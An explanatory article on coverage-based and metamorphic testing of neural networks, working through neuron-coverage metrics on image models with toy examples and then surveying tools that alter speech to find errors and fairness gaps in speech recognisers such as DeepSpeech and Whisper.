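# Coverage-Based Testing of Neural Networks for Speech, Audio and Text

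## What is coverage-based testing, and how does it work on images?

Coverage-based testing judges how thoroughly a set of test inputs, called a test suite, exercises a neural network, and finds further inputs that exercise more of it. Engineers usually report test results as accuracy, the share of inputs the model gets right, which depends only on the model's outputs. Coverage depends instead on the numbers the network computes on the way to an output. A test suite has high coverage if its inputs together produce a wide range of internal activity. Software engineering researchers introduced the approach in 2017, and most of the work since then has concerned image models, as Ren, Song and colleagues observe in *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026). The typical subjects are digit readers, photo classifiers and networks that steer cars.

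### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Coverage-based testing comes from the testing of ordinary programs. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes, and branch coverage is the share of its decision outcomes that at least one test produces. Low coverage is a problem because no test can expose an error in a line it never runs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bug that appears only when the input equals one particular hexadecimal number, 0xdeadbeef. Random tests will almost never hit that number, but the coverage report will at least show that no test has taken that path. Safety standards build on these measures. One European space-software standard requires 100% statement coverage at two of its critical levels, according to *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018). For the most critical avionics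 software, the guidance calls for a stricter measure, under which the tests must show each condition in a decision changing the outcome on its own.

These measures are uninformative for neural networks. Each neuron in a network multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero. The same instructions run whether the photograph shows a cat or a truck. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that the underlying code does contain branches, but most of them depend on the sizes of the matrices, which the architecture fixes in advance. What the model has learned is stored in its weights rather than in branches of the code. In most of the models Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code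 but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

They therefore counted neurons. Write $N$ for the set of neurons, $T$ for the test suite and $\phi(x,n)$ for the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, that is, the number the neuron computes. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test input:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \exists x\in T,\ \phi(x,n)>t\}|}{|N|}$$

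The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper has "for all" where this one has "there exists", but the paper's prose and algorithm show that one input is enough to cover a neuron. In the paper's illustration, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, giving a coverage of 62.5%.

The threshold reflects the idea that a neuron's influence on later layers shrinks with its value and vanishes at zero, so a neuron that stays at zero resembles a statement that never runs. The analogy is loose, because a neuron below the threshold can still affect the prediction, as Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) object in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. This is clearly true when the threshold is above zero. Many layers in image networks slide a small filter across the picture, so a single neuron produces a grid of values. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) averages the grid into one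 number before comparing it with the threshold.

A toy network makes the arithmetic concrete. It has two layers of two neurons each, $a$ and $b$ in the first layer, $c$ and $d$ in the second. Suppose that every neuron stayed between 0 and 1 on the training data, and that three test inputs produce these activations:

| Input | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
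| $x_2$ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $x_3$ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only neurons $a$ and $c$ of the four count as activated, so neuron coverage is 2/4, or 50%. The first input alone is enough to reach 50%. The third does not increase coverage, although it drives $c$ to a value the network never produced in training.

### Finer measures

Neuron coverage also reaches its maximum quickly on real networks. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) warn in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a handful of training inputs can bring it to 100%. Odena and Goodfellow cite a case in which 25 random images from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, brought it close to 100%. When so few images are enough, coverage cannot show whether a suite of 10,000 images tests a network more thoroughly than a suite of 100.

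Ma and colleagues responded with a family of stricter criteria. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron, $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. Then they divide that range into $k$ equal sections $S^n_1,\dots,S^n_k$ and ask how many of the sections the test suite reaches. This is k-multisection coverage:

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{i:\ \exists x\in T,\ \phi(x,n)\in S^n_i\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

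With $k=4$, the toy network has 16 sections. The three inputs reach two sections each of $a$, $b$ and $d$, and one of $c$, so coverage is 7/16, or 44%.

Values outside the training range get criteria of their own. Let $U$ be the set of neurons that some test input pushes above $\mathrm{high}_n$, and $D$ the set that some test input pushes below $\mathrm{low}_n$. Boundary coverage counts both kinds of excursion, and strong-activation coverage counts only the upper kind:

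$$\mathrm{NBC}(T)=\frac{|U|+|D|}{2\,|N|},\qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(T)=\frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

In the toy network only $c$ leaves its range, on $x_3$, which gives 1/8 and 1/4. The last ratio in the family, top-k coverage, looks at rank within a layer. If $\mathrm{top}_k(x,l)$ stands for the $k$ neurons with the largest values in layer $l$ on input $x$, then

$$\mathrm{TKNC}(T)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in T}\bigcup_{l}\mathrm{top}_k(x,l)\right|}{|N|}$$

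With $k=1$, neuron $a$ has the highest activation in the first layer on $x_1$ and $x_2$, $b$ has the highest on $x_3$, and $c$ always has the highest in the second layer, so coverage is 3/4.

These criteria are much harder to satisfy. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, a small digit classifier with 52 neurons reached 64.5% k-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections per neuron and 37.3% with 10,000. VGG-19, a photo classifier with about 16,000 neurons, reached 13.5% k-multisection coverage with 10,000 sections and only 2.8% boundary coverage. Its k-multisection coverage was low partly because Ma and colleagues used 5,000 test photographs. Each photograph lands in at most one section per neuron, so coverage could not have exceeded 50%.

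They also added adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong, and coverage rose. In one digit-recognition model, strong-activation coverage rose from 13.5% to 27.7%. But the enlarged test suite had twice as many images, so its size alone may explain some of the increase. Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) call the link between neuron coverage and test suite strength a hypothesis, and it remains disputed.

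All the criteria so far examine neurons one at a time or by rank. Odena and Goodfellow treat the activations as a single point in space and ask whether the network has been near that point before. Let $h(x)$ be the vector of activations on input $x$ and $C$ the collection of inputs stored so far. An input counts as new coverage if

$$\min_{c\in C}\ \lVert h(x)-h(c)\rVert_2 > L$$

where $L$ is a distance that the tester picks. Coverage is then the number of stored points, or roughly the number of regions that the suite has visited, and Yuan and colleagues accordingly call it cluster-based coverage. With $L=0.5$ in the toy network, $x_2$ lies 0.33 from $x_1$ and adds nothing, while $x_3$ lies 1.06 away and opens a second region. In practice TensorFuzz uses an approximate nearest-neighbour search for speed, and it often worked well with only the final layer's values or those of the layer before.

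Yuan and colleagues went further and dropped thresholds altogether. Their measure, Neural Coverage or NLC, rests on covariance: the average, over the test suite, of the product of two neurons' deviations from their means. It is large and positive when the two rise and fall together, and large and negative when one rises as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely its values spread. For each layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, NLC adds up the absolute covariances of all pairs and divides by the number of pairs. It then sums over the layers:

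$$\mathrm{NLC}(T)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}\left|\mathrm{cov}_T(n_i,n_j)\right|$$

In the toy network, the first layer contributes 0.047 and the second 0.035, for a total NLC of 0.082. NLC is not a percentage, so this total has no maximum to compare it with.

It can also fall when tests are added, which is odd for a coverage measure. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, give the example of a neuron with activations +10 and −10, whose variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, though the larger suite is surely no worse. Yuan and colleagues knew of the problem and update the value only when it rises, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In the same example, the final value is 100 if the ±10 pair comes first and 62.5 if it comes last.

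The next table shows how each measure grows as the three toy inputs arrive in order.

| Measure | After $x_1$ | After $x_2$ | After $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage ($t=0.5$) | 2/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| k-multisection ($k=4$) | 4/16 | 6/16 | 7/16 |
| Boundary | 0/8 | 0/8 | 1/8 |
| Strong activation | 0/4 | 0/4 | 1/4 |
| Top-k ($k=1$) | 2/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| TensorFuzz regions ($L=0.5$) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
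| NLC | 0 | 0.008 | 0.082 |

Whether $x_2$ is worth having depends on the measure, so the choice of measure matters a good deal when a search uses it to decide which inputs to keep.

### The generation loop

Coverage-guided generation is such a search. It too has a parent in ordinary software, where tools such as AFL and libFuzzer make random changes to a program's input files and keep the changed files that reach new code. For networks, TensorFuzz and a later tool, DeepHunter (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018), run much the same loop:

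1. Choose a seed, an existing input, from a pool. TensorFuzz favours inputs that joined the pool recently, on the theory that they are the likeliest to lead somewhere new. DeepHunter favours those it has seldom altered.
2. Alter the seed with a mutation operator, a rule such as "add noise" or "rotate by a few degrees".
3. Run the model on the altered input and record both its output and its activations. Both tools do this in batches, since graphics processors handle many inputs at once.
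4. Ask the oracle, whatever decides whether an output is wrong, for a verdict. If the output is wrong, save the input as a failure.
5. Compare the activations with the coverage so far. If the altered input raises coverage, add it to the pool so that later rounds can alter it again. If not, discard it.

The loop repeats until the time or computing budget runs out. (The word "mutation" causes some confusion here: mutation testing, as in *DeepMutation* (2018), plants faults in the model, its training data or its training program to see whether a test suite notices them, whereas a mutation operator in this loop alters only the input.)

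The fifth step distinguishes the loop from random search, because small changes can add up and lead toward unfamiliar activity. To test whether this helps, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with deliberately unsafe arithmetic, so that some rare inputs would make it return "not a number". The guided search found such an input in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

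In a second experiment, they compared a 32-bit digit classifier with a 16-bit copy. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images, but for 70% of the images it started from, the guided search found a slightly altered version on which they disagreed. Random search with the same number of alterations found none. These results are strong, but they cover only one small dataset and numerical faults.

Building alterations on top of one another can also leave a picture unrecognisable after, say, twenty rounds. Xie and colleagues therefore restrict how DeepHunter uses its eight operators. Four change pixel values (brightness, contrast, blur and noise) and four move pixels around (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating). An image may undergo only one pixel-moving operation in its whole history, because a second is more likely to make it meaningless. Operations on pixel values may repeat within a budget.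 If fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of the pixels have changed, each may change by any amount; otherwise no pixel may change by as much as $\beta\times 255$, where 255 is the full range of a pixel and $\beta$ is a fraction that the tester sets. DeepHunter treats an image within this budget as still meaning the same thing to a person, without checking that it does.

### Where the right answer comes from

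The fourth step poses the hardest problem because, unlike test images from a labelled collection, newly generated images don't come with correct answers. Paying people to label millions of them would defeat the purpose.

Pei and colleagues avoid labels by running several models that do the same job. If two networks call a picture a car and a third calls it a face, at least one of them is wrong. Their tool does not wait for such disagreements to turn up at random, either. It starts from a picture that all the models assign to the same class $c$, picks one model $F_j$ to turn against the others, picks a neuron $n$ that no test has yet activated, and changes the picture so as to increase

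$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2\,\phi(x,n)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that model $k$ assigns to class $c$. The first two terms push the models apart and the third raises coverage, while the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. Since every term is a smooth enough function of the pixels, the tool can compute in which direction to move each pixel, much as training computes how to move each weight.

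Constraints keep the picture plausible, for instance by allowing only uniform brightening or darkening. Under that constraint, a steering network correctly turned left on one road image but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Across 15 models, the tool took about a second on a laptop to find each input that exposed an error. However, the method requires several comparable models and misses any mistake that all of them share.

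A metamorphic relation needs only one model. It is a rule that says how the output should behave when the input changes in a given way. *DeepRoad* (2018) sets it out formally for a program $p$ with a change $f_I$ to the input and a matching change $f_O$ to the output:

$$p(f_I(i))=f_O(p(i))$$

Testers can check a program that computes sines without knowing the sine of 0.73, by confirming that its results for 0.73 and −0.73 differ only in sign. Similarly, a steering network should choose about the same steering angle when rain is added to an image of a dry road, so testers can count a large change as an error even though nobody has labelled the altered image.

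Tian and colleagues built DeepTest on this idea and tried it on three networks from an open self-driving competition run by the online-education company Udacity. Its operators imitate what happens to a camera on a car. Brightness adds a constant of 10 to 100 to every pixel, and contrast multiplies every pixel by 1.2 to 3. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, over windows from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels in the simplest version. Rotation turns the picture by 3 to 30 degrees, and other operators shift, scale and shear it. Photoshop filters add rain and fog.

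A greedy search applies two operators at a time, keeps the resulting image if it raises neuron coverage, and tries the operators that worked again before trying others. On one of the networks, 100 original images activated 46% of the neurons. Adding 7,000 images, each altered by a single operator, raised this to 75%, while the search reached 88% with only 254 altered images. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of guidance, because the search could also combine operators.

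Demanding an identical steering angle on the altered image would produce a flood of false alarms, because a car can safely steer a little more or less. DeepTest therefore allows for the error the model already makes. Let $\hat\theta_i$ be the human driver's angle for the original image $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ the model's angle after alteration $t$, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$ the model's mean squared error on the original images. The model passes if

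$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{ti})^2\le\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$$

The human label of the original image therefore also serves as the label for the altered one. This fails for large rotations, because turning the road by 30 degrees may well change the correct steering angle. Tian and colleagues therefore count errors from the simple operators only where the model's average error on the altered images stays within a margin $\epsilon$ of its average error on the originals. But this filter can also discard real errors. If an ordinary change in brightness causes large errors on every image, the average error rises beyond the margin and the filter discards the operator, just as it would discard one that changed the correct answer.

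With $\lambda=5$ and $\epsilon=0.03$, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors: 4,448 under fog, 741 under rain, 820 from the guided search and 330 from the simple operators. One network, Rambo, made 4,112 of the fog errors. The researchers checked by hand and judged 130 of the reported errors to be false alarms.

The number of errors found with a metamorphic relation depends heavily on the tolerance, so the count means little unless the tolerance is also given. For the simple operators, the total falls from 23,391 errors at $\lambda=1$ to three at $\lambda=10$. More errors remain for fog and rain, with 2,801 and 63 respectively at $\lambda=10$.

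### What images make easy

Three assumptions run through all of these methods, and images satisfy them so readily that they are easy to overlook.

Pixels are numbers on a fine scale, so any image can be changed by an amount too small to see. When Odena and Goodfellow used TensorFuzz to test a model that writes one character at a time, they had to delete, insert or substitute whole characters because they could not add noise to a string.

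Testing on images relies on the assumption that small changes preserve the label. For example, a road that bends to the left still does so when the picture is slightly darker. DeepTest's trouble with rotation shows that this assumption has limits even for images, but the tester can usually reduce the change until the assumption holds. In text, substituting a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the tester can't make that substitution any smaller.

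An image model takes pictures of a set size and passes each one through the same neurons, so $|N|$ in the formulas above is constant and each neuron can be matched from one picture to the next. Recordings and sentences vary in length, and a recurrent network reads them step by step, applying the same neurons at every step. A tester therefore has to decide whether a neuron applied at ten steps counts as one neuron or ten.

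## How do testers alter speech, and what errors have they found?

Like an image, a sound recording consists of numbers on a fine scale. These numbers, called samples, are measurements of air pressure taken many thousands of times a second, and software can raise or lower each one by an amount too small to hear. Most of the image operators therefore have some counterpart in sound. The outputs differ more than the inputs, because a speech recogniser returns a sentence, which can be partly wrong, instead of a label or a steering angle.

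### From sound wave to transcript

Most speech recognisers first turn the sound wave into features. The software cuts the recording into overlapping windows a few hundredths of a second long and calculates how much energy each window contains at each frequency. This produces a spectrogram, a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Human hearing separates low tones better than high ones, so the software usually groups the frequencies into bands that are wider at higher frequencies (the mel scale).

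The next steps depend on the system. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) tested DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recogniser. Its recurrent network reads the features window by window and predicts letters, then a separate language model corrects the spelling. Whisper, a newer recogniser from OpenAI, uses a transformer to convert a stretch of spectrogram into a transcript, token by token.

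The correction step complicates testing because the language model can repair a misspelt word proposed by the network, so the tester sees no failure even though the network responded differently. The language model can also introduce errors by replacing a correct but unusual word with a likelier one. In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tested Whisper on sentences whose words are hard to guess from context, so that its transcripts would depend mainly on the sound.

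### Sound operators and their image counterparts

The tools in this section alter the sound wave, or the synthetic voice that produces it, rather than the spectrogram. A tester could in principle blur or rotate a spectrogram like a picture, but rotating it would turn time into frequency, and the result would not correspond to speech.

| Image operator | Closest sound operator | How far the likeness goes |
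|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Volume | Brightness adds a constant to every pixel, while volume multiplies every sample by one |
| Contrast | Dynamic range compression | Compression makes loud passages quieter or quiet ones louder, much like lowering contrast |
| Blur | Low-pass filter | Both remove fine detail, which in sound means the high frequencies |
| Noise | White noise | The arithmetic is the same |
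| Scaling | Speed | Both stretch or squeeze, but simple stretching of sound also changes its pitch |
| Shifting | Trimming silence at the ends | Both change where the content begins |
| Rotation, shearing | None | A wave has only one axis, time |
| None | Reverberation | A room adds delayed, weaker copies of the sound to itself |

The closest visual equivalent of reverberation would be faint, shifted copies of an image laid over the original, and none of the image tools described earlier has an operator that does this.

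Du and colleagues list eight operators for DeepCruiser:

- add white noise;
- raise or lower the pitch;
- trim silence from the beginning and end;
- change the speed;
- change the volume;
- compress the dynamic range;
- apply a low-pass filter, which weakens frequencies above a cutoff;
- apply a high-pass filter, which weakens frequencies below a cutoff.

Their text also names a ninth, which extracts the harmonic part of the sound, but their table of operators omits it.

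ASRTest, a later tool by Ji, Feng and colleagues (2022), has three families of operators, which change characteristics of the speech, inject noise and simulate reverberation, according to *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?* (Lau, Tan and colleagues, 2023).

*AequeVox* (Rajan, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2021) also uses eight operators and gives their formulas and settings. In the formulas, $y(t)$ is the sound wave at time $t$. The last column of the table gives average ratings from 200 online listeners, where 10 means "just as comprehensible as the original".

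| Operator | What happens to the wave | Mildest to harshest setting | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | $y(t)+R$, with $R$ random | Signal-to-noise ratio 10 to 2 | 7.22 to 6.84 |
| Amplitude | $c\,y(t)$ | $c$ from 0.5 to 0.1 | 7.63 to 7.18 |
| Speed | $y(ct)$ | $c$ from 0.9 to 0.5 | 7.78 to 6.78 |
| Clipping | Values beyond $\pm c$ become $\pm c$ | $c$ from 0.05 to 0.01 | 7.42 to 6.97 |
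| Drop | Random 20-millisecond pieces become silent | 5% to 25% of pieces | 7.90 to 7.07 |
| Frame | 10% of pieces become silent | Pieces of 10 to 50 milliseconds | 7.45 to 7.38 |
| High-pass filter | Low frequencies fade | Cutoff from 500 to 900 Hz | 7.76 to 7.41 |
| Low-pass filter | High frequencies fade | Cutoff from 900 to 500 Hz | 7.34 to 7.03 |

Cutting out pieces of the recording imitates a bad connection, and clipping imitates a microphone or amplifier that the sound overloads.

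### When the words stop being the same

All these operators rely on the metamorphic relation that the transcript should stay the same because a person would still hear the same words. Each operator can break this relation in a different way.

Changing the volume is the safest way to alter speech, since multiplying every sample by the same number preserves the shape of the wave. It fails only when the speech becomes inaudible or so loud that the equipment clips it. White noise hides the quietest sounds first. A strong low-pass filter can make "sail" and "fail" sound alike by removing the high-frequency hiss that distinguishes them. Reverberation does the most harm when the echo of one syllable covers the next.

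Dropping short pieces of a recording can change what the speaker said. Losing 20 milliseconds leaves most of a vowel intact but may remove the "t" at the end of "can't", which reverses the meaning of the sentence. Careless trimming can also remove a soft consonant at the start or end of a recording.

Distortions also add up, so Du and colleagues limit how often the tool may alter the same seed, much as DeepHunter does for images. They group their operators by whether they affect volume, speed or clearness, counting the filters under volume and pitch under speed. Each property may change at most once between a seed and its descendants. They chose the settings so that a single change should not affect what a person hears, and they checked by hand that the 100 seed recordings were of good quality, but they did not ask listeners about the altered recordings. They acknowledge that some reported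 failures may be false, particularly when the original is already faint or noisy.

Rajan and colleagues did ask listeners to rate the altered speech, so their set is better checked. No setting scored below 6.78 on average, and about 83% scored above 7. Still, the ratings are hard to interpret. Halving the volume hardly obscures any word, yet it scored only 7.63, less than a point above the 6.78 for playing the speech at half speed. The mildest settings averaged 24% below the full rating and the harshest only 29% below, so the listeners may have been judging how odd the recording sounded more than whether they could follow it. They also heard only one speaker, a woman whose native language is English. A better check would be to have people write down what they hear, then compare their transcripts with the original text.

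Listeners and recognisers diverged widely on the two slowest speed settings. Listeners rated these settings 6.94 and 6.78, close to their ratings for heavy noise, but the recognisers' average word error rate reached 0.89. Rajan and colleagues left both settings out of their main results because the alteration itself might have caused the errors. This was cautious, but if the ratings are right, it excluded some of the clearest failures they found.

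### Deciding when a transcript is wrong

An image classifier fails when its label changes. Applying the same rule to speech would count every altered comma as a failure, so testers measure how much of the transcript is wrong. The usual measure is word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. The errors are counted using the alignment of the two sentences that needs the fewest corrections.

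Wilbrand Peña and colleagues report that Whisper transcribed "A pound of sugar costs more than eggs" as "A town of Shubber costs more than eggs". Two of the eight words are wrong, so the word error rate is 2/8, or 25%. In another of their cases, "The boy was there when the sun rose" became "The people who was there were the sunrobes". Correcting this takes at least five edits (three substitutions, one deletion and one insertion), so the word error rate is 5/8, or 62.5%.

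In DeepCruiser, a test fails when the word or character error rate exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 30%, the sentence about the sunrise would fail and the one about sugar would pass. At 20%, both would fail. The number of errors a tool reports therefore depends partly on the threshold its user chose, as with DeepTest's tolerance for steering angles.

Word error rate also ignores meaning. If a recogniser turns "turn on the light" into "turn on the night", the rate is 25%. If it merely drops "the", the rate is also 25%, though any voice assistant could still carry out the command. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues therefore guide their search by a different measure. They remove common words such as "the" and "of", reduce the remaining words to their dictionary forms, and calculate what share of the original ones survives:

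$$F_1=\frac{|W_{\text{original}}\cap W_{\text{transcript}}|}{|W_{\text{original}}|}$$

The sugar sentence keeps two of its four content words, "cost" and "egg", so $F_1$ is 0.5, which just meets the target of 0.5 or less. Dropping "the" from the command leaves $F_1$ at 1. But $F_1$ doesn't depend on word order, and it may not change when a negation is lost, because standard lists of excluded common words include "not".

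Before comparing two texts, the tester has to remove differences that do not matter. Lau and colleagues convert both to lower case, delete punctuation except apostrophes, expand abbreviations and write numerals as words. Otherwise "Mr" for "Mister" or "1" for "one" would count as an error.

The tester also has to choose what to compare the altered recording's transcript with. Using the correct text requires a human transcription, and it blames the alteration for mistakes the recogniser was already making. DeepSpeech, for example, had a word error rate of 11% on clean audiobook recordings. Using the transcript of the unaltered recording avoids both problems but misses any mistake that appears in both transcripts. For one of their experiments, Du and colleagues altered only recordings that DeepSpeech had transcribed perfectly, so every error they counted appeared after the alteration.

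Some alterations should change the transcript a little. The operators in *ASTER* (2023) imitate stuttering, for example by splitting words, inserting fillers such as "um" and repeating sounds or whole words. If a recogniser writes down a repeated word but the reference transcript contains it only once, the repetition counts as an insertion error. The tester therefore has to decide in advance whether a good transcript should include the repetition.

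### Searching by uncertainty

DeepCruiser uses coverage to decide which altered recordings to keep, with criteria designed for the states of a recurrent network. Most later speech tools abandoned coverage. Ji and colleagues guide ASRTest by how unsure the recogniser is of its output, which they measure with Gini impurity. For a set of probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$, it is

$$G=1-\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i^2$$

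The impurity is 0 if the model gives one letter a probability of 1, 0.18 if it gives two letters probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 if it gives each of them 0.5. The idea is that a recording with high impurity is close to one that the model gets wrong. The tool needs the model's output probabilities but not its neuron activations.

Ji and colleagues tried ASRTest on four recognition models with four widely used datasets, and on one industrial system. Retraining the models on the generated recordings improved recognition by 19.1% on average, which shows that the altered recordings make useful training data. The gain is weaker evidence for guiding the search by uncertainty, because randomly altered recordings might also have helped. Such a search also tends to miss recordings that the model gets wrong with full confidence.

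### Comparing groups of speakers

AequeVox tests whether distorting speech makes a recogniser unfair to some groups of speakers. Rajan and colleagues count it as unfair if the same distortion raises the error rate much more for one group than for another. For example, a recogniser may transcribe two groups equally well in a quiet room but one of them much worse in a noisy street.

AequeVox does not require correct transcripts. Instead, it runs two recognisers on each recording and counts the word changes needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer transcript. Call the average of this disagreement for a group $d$ before the alteration and $d^T$ after it. The increase for the group is $D=d^T-d$. The tool reports a violation against a base group $B$, compared with another group $k$, if

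$$D_B-D_k>\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the tester sets. In the paper's illustration, noise raises the average disagreement from two words to four for one group and from four to 25 for another. The increases are two and 21, so the noise harms the second group far more.

Like DeepXplore, AequeVox uses disagreement between models as a stand-in for error, so it misses any mistake that its models share. Trouble with a certain accent is one mistake that recognisers are likely to share.

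Rajan and colleagues tested the commercial recognisers of Google, Microsoft and IBM in pairs. Non-native speakers of English had on average 109% more violations than native speakers, women had 529% more than men, and speakers from Nigeria had 157% more than speakers from the English Midlands. These figures count violations of the inequality above, not misrecognised words.

The totals also sum violations at four thresholds, from 0.01 to 0.15, so one large gap counts four times. The counts were 92 for women and 12 for men at the strictest threshold, 0.01, and 10 and 3 at 0.15. The count was higher for women at every threshold, but the ratio falls from almost eight to just over three.

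The samples were also tiny. The comparison of men and women used 32 clips from eight speakers, and the Nigerian and Midlands datasets had four clips each. The accent dataset had 28 clips for seven language groups. In it, Indonesian speakers had 311 violations, native English speakers had 312, and Korean speakers had 1,086. With so few voices, one unusual speaker could shift the result for a whole group. The study is better evidence that the method can detect differences between groups than of how large those differences are in the wider population.

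The tool can also flag fragile words, which appear far less often in the transcripts after an alteration than before it. Rajan and colleagues checked these predictions by testing each recogniser on synthesised sentences in heavy noise, 50 with flagged words and 50 with words predicted to be robust. Microsoft's system made 23 errors on the flagged words and none on the robust ones, and Google's made 15 and none. IBM's made 30 and 21, so the predictions were much less useful for IBM's system.

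### Synthesised speech

Testers who start from text do not have to check whether an alteration preserved the words. A text-to-speech program reads a sentence aloud, and that sentence serves as the correct transcript. But the testers must trust the program to pronounce the sentence properly.

*CrossASR++* (Asyrofi, Yang and Lo, 2021) uses several recognisers to guard against bad pronunciation in synthesised speech. Each recogniser transcribes the same recording. The recogniser under test passes if its transcript matches the text, and fails if its transcript is wrong but at least one other recogniser's is right. If every recogniser is wrong, the case is indeterminable, because the recording may be at fault.

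The number of failures found for a recogniser therefore depends on which other recognisers are tested with it. Asyrofi and colleagues ran the tool on 20,000 sentences from the European Parliament, in five rounds of an hour each, and found 1,934 failures across four recognisers, compared with 1,532 for an older version of the tool. When they added a fifth recogniser, the failures they found for DeepSpeech rose from 319 to 399, because the fifth could transcribe some recordings that all the others had got wrong, and those recordings now counted as failures.

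The tool chooses its next sentences with a failure estimator, a text classifier that learns from earlier results which sentences are likely to cause failures. With five recognisers, it found 1,574 failures without an estimator and 2,577 with the best one. DeepHunter uses coverage to guide its search, which favours inputs unlike earlier ones, whereas the estimator favours sentences that resemble earlier failures. This raises the failure count efficiently, but a developer may learn little more from a hundred sentences that fail on the same difficult name than from one.

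*ASDF* (Yuen, Pang and colleagues, 2023) extends the tool to generate more tests from a small collection of text. It takes the sentences that caused failures, rewrites them and synthesises them again. It can change the tense, switch between singular and plural, delete adjacent words or find a new sentence containing a homophone of the misrecognised word. These edits would invalidate an ordinary metamorphic test because they change the correct transcript along with the speech, so ASDF uses the rewritten text as the new correct transcript. If no recogniser transcribes the new sentence correctly, ASDF discards it. The rewriting increased the number of failed texts by 22.3% on average. ASDF also reports which phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, occur most often in the misrecognised words.

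Testing with synthetic speech assumes that a recogniser which fails on a synthetic voice would also fail on a human one. Lau and colleagues tested this assumption with five recognisers, four text-to-speech programs and 21,925 sentences with human recordings. They counted a false alarm when a recogniser got the human version right but the synthetic version wrong, and at least one other recogniser also got the synthetic version wrong.

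False alarms were common, making up 21% of the synthesised recordings for DeepSpeech (18,230 of 87,700) and 34% for wav2vec2, the highest rate. Vosk, a lightweight recogniser, had only 13%, but mainly because it also did badly on many of the human recordings, so its failures on synthetic speech could not count as false alarms. These percentages are shares of all synthesised recordings, including those that caused no failure, so false alarms must make up a higher share of the reported failures.

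Google's synthetic voice produced false alarms in 17% of cases, compared with 32% for the robotic-sounding Espeak. Lau and colleagues listened to 500 false alarms and often found slurred word endings, which led recognisers to transcribe "officers" as "offices" and "asked" as "ask". Comparing several recognisers does not remove such cases, because if even one outputs "officers", the others' "offices" is counted as a failure.

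Rajan and colleagues further object that text-to-speech programs do not fully reproduce the traces of origin, age and gender in a speaker's voice, so they insist on human recordings for fairness tests.

### A test of Whisper

Most of the recognisers in these studies predate Whisper. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues tested Whisper itself, though only its smallest version, "tiny". Their tool, GATAS, changes the speech inside a text-to-speech program, before any sound exists. The program represents each phoneme of a sentence as a vector of 512 numbers. GATAS mixes the vector $h_i$ of phoneme $i$ with a random vector $z_i$:

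$$h_i'=(1-\kappa_i)\,h_i+\kappa_i z_i,\qquad 0\le\kappa_i\le 1$$

With $\kappa_i=0$ the phoneme keeps its original form, and larger values move it further from that form. The program then turns the mixed vectors into audio. An evolutionary search keeps the sets of $\kappa$ values that best combine leaving few of the original content words in Whisper's transcript with keeping the sound close to the original. Each search may query Whisper up to 10,000 times, and the average was about 5,067.

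Wilbrand Peña and colleagues tested whether changing the phonemes was better than changing the wave by running the same search with white noise mixed directly into the waveform. GATAS changed 98% of the transcripts, and the version with noise in the wave changed 99%. But ten listeners rated the sound quality of the GATAS recordings at 4.81 out of 5, close to the 4.92 for unaltered synthetic speech, and rated the noisy recordings at only 1.24. A search that alters the wave without regard to how speech works tends to change transcripts by making the words hard to hear.

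The 98% is the share of 100 sentences whose transcripts changed at all. A single altered word counts, even if the search did not reach its target of losing half the content words.

A more serious problem is that the phoneme vectors determine which sounds the synthetic voice makes. If the search moves the first sound of "pound" far enough, the voice may actually say "town", and Whisper's transcription would be correct. Listeners rated the recordings' clarity and coherence, but neither rating measures whether they heard the original words. "Town of Shubber" looks like a recogniser's mistake, but confirming that would require listeners to transcribe the recording themselves.

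### Other models that process sound

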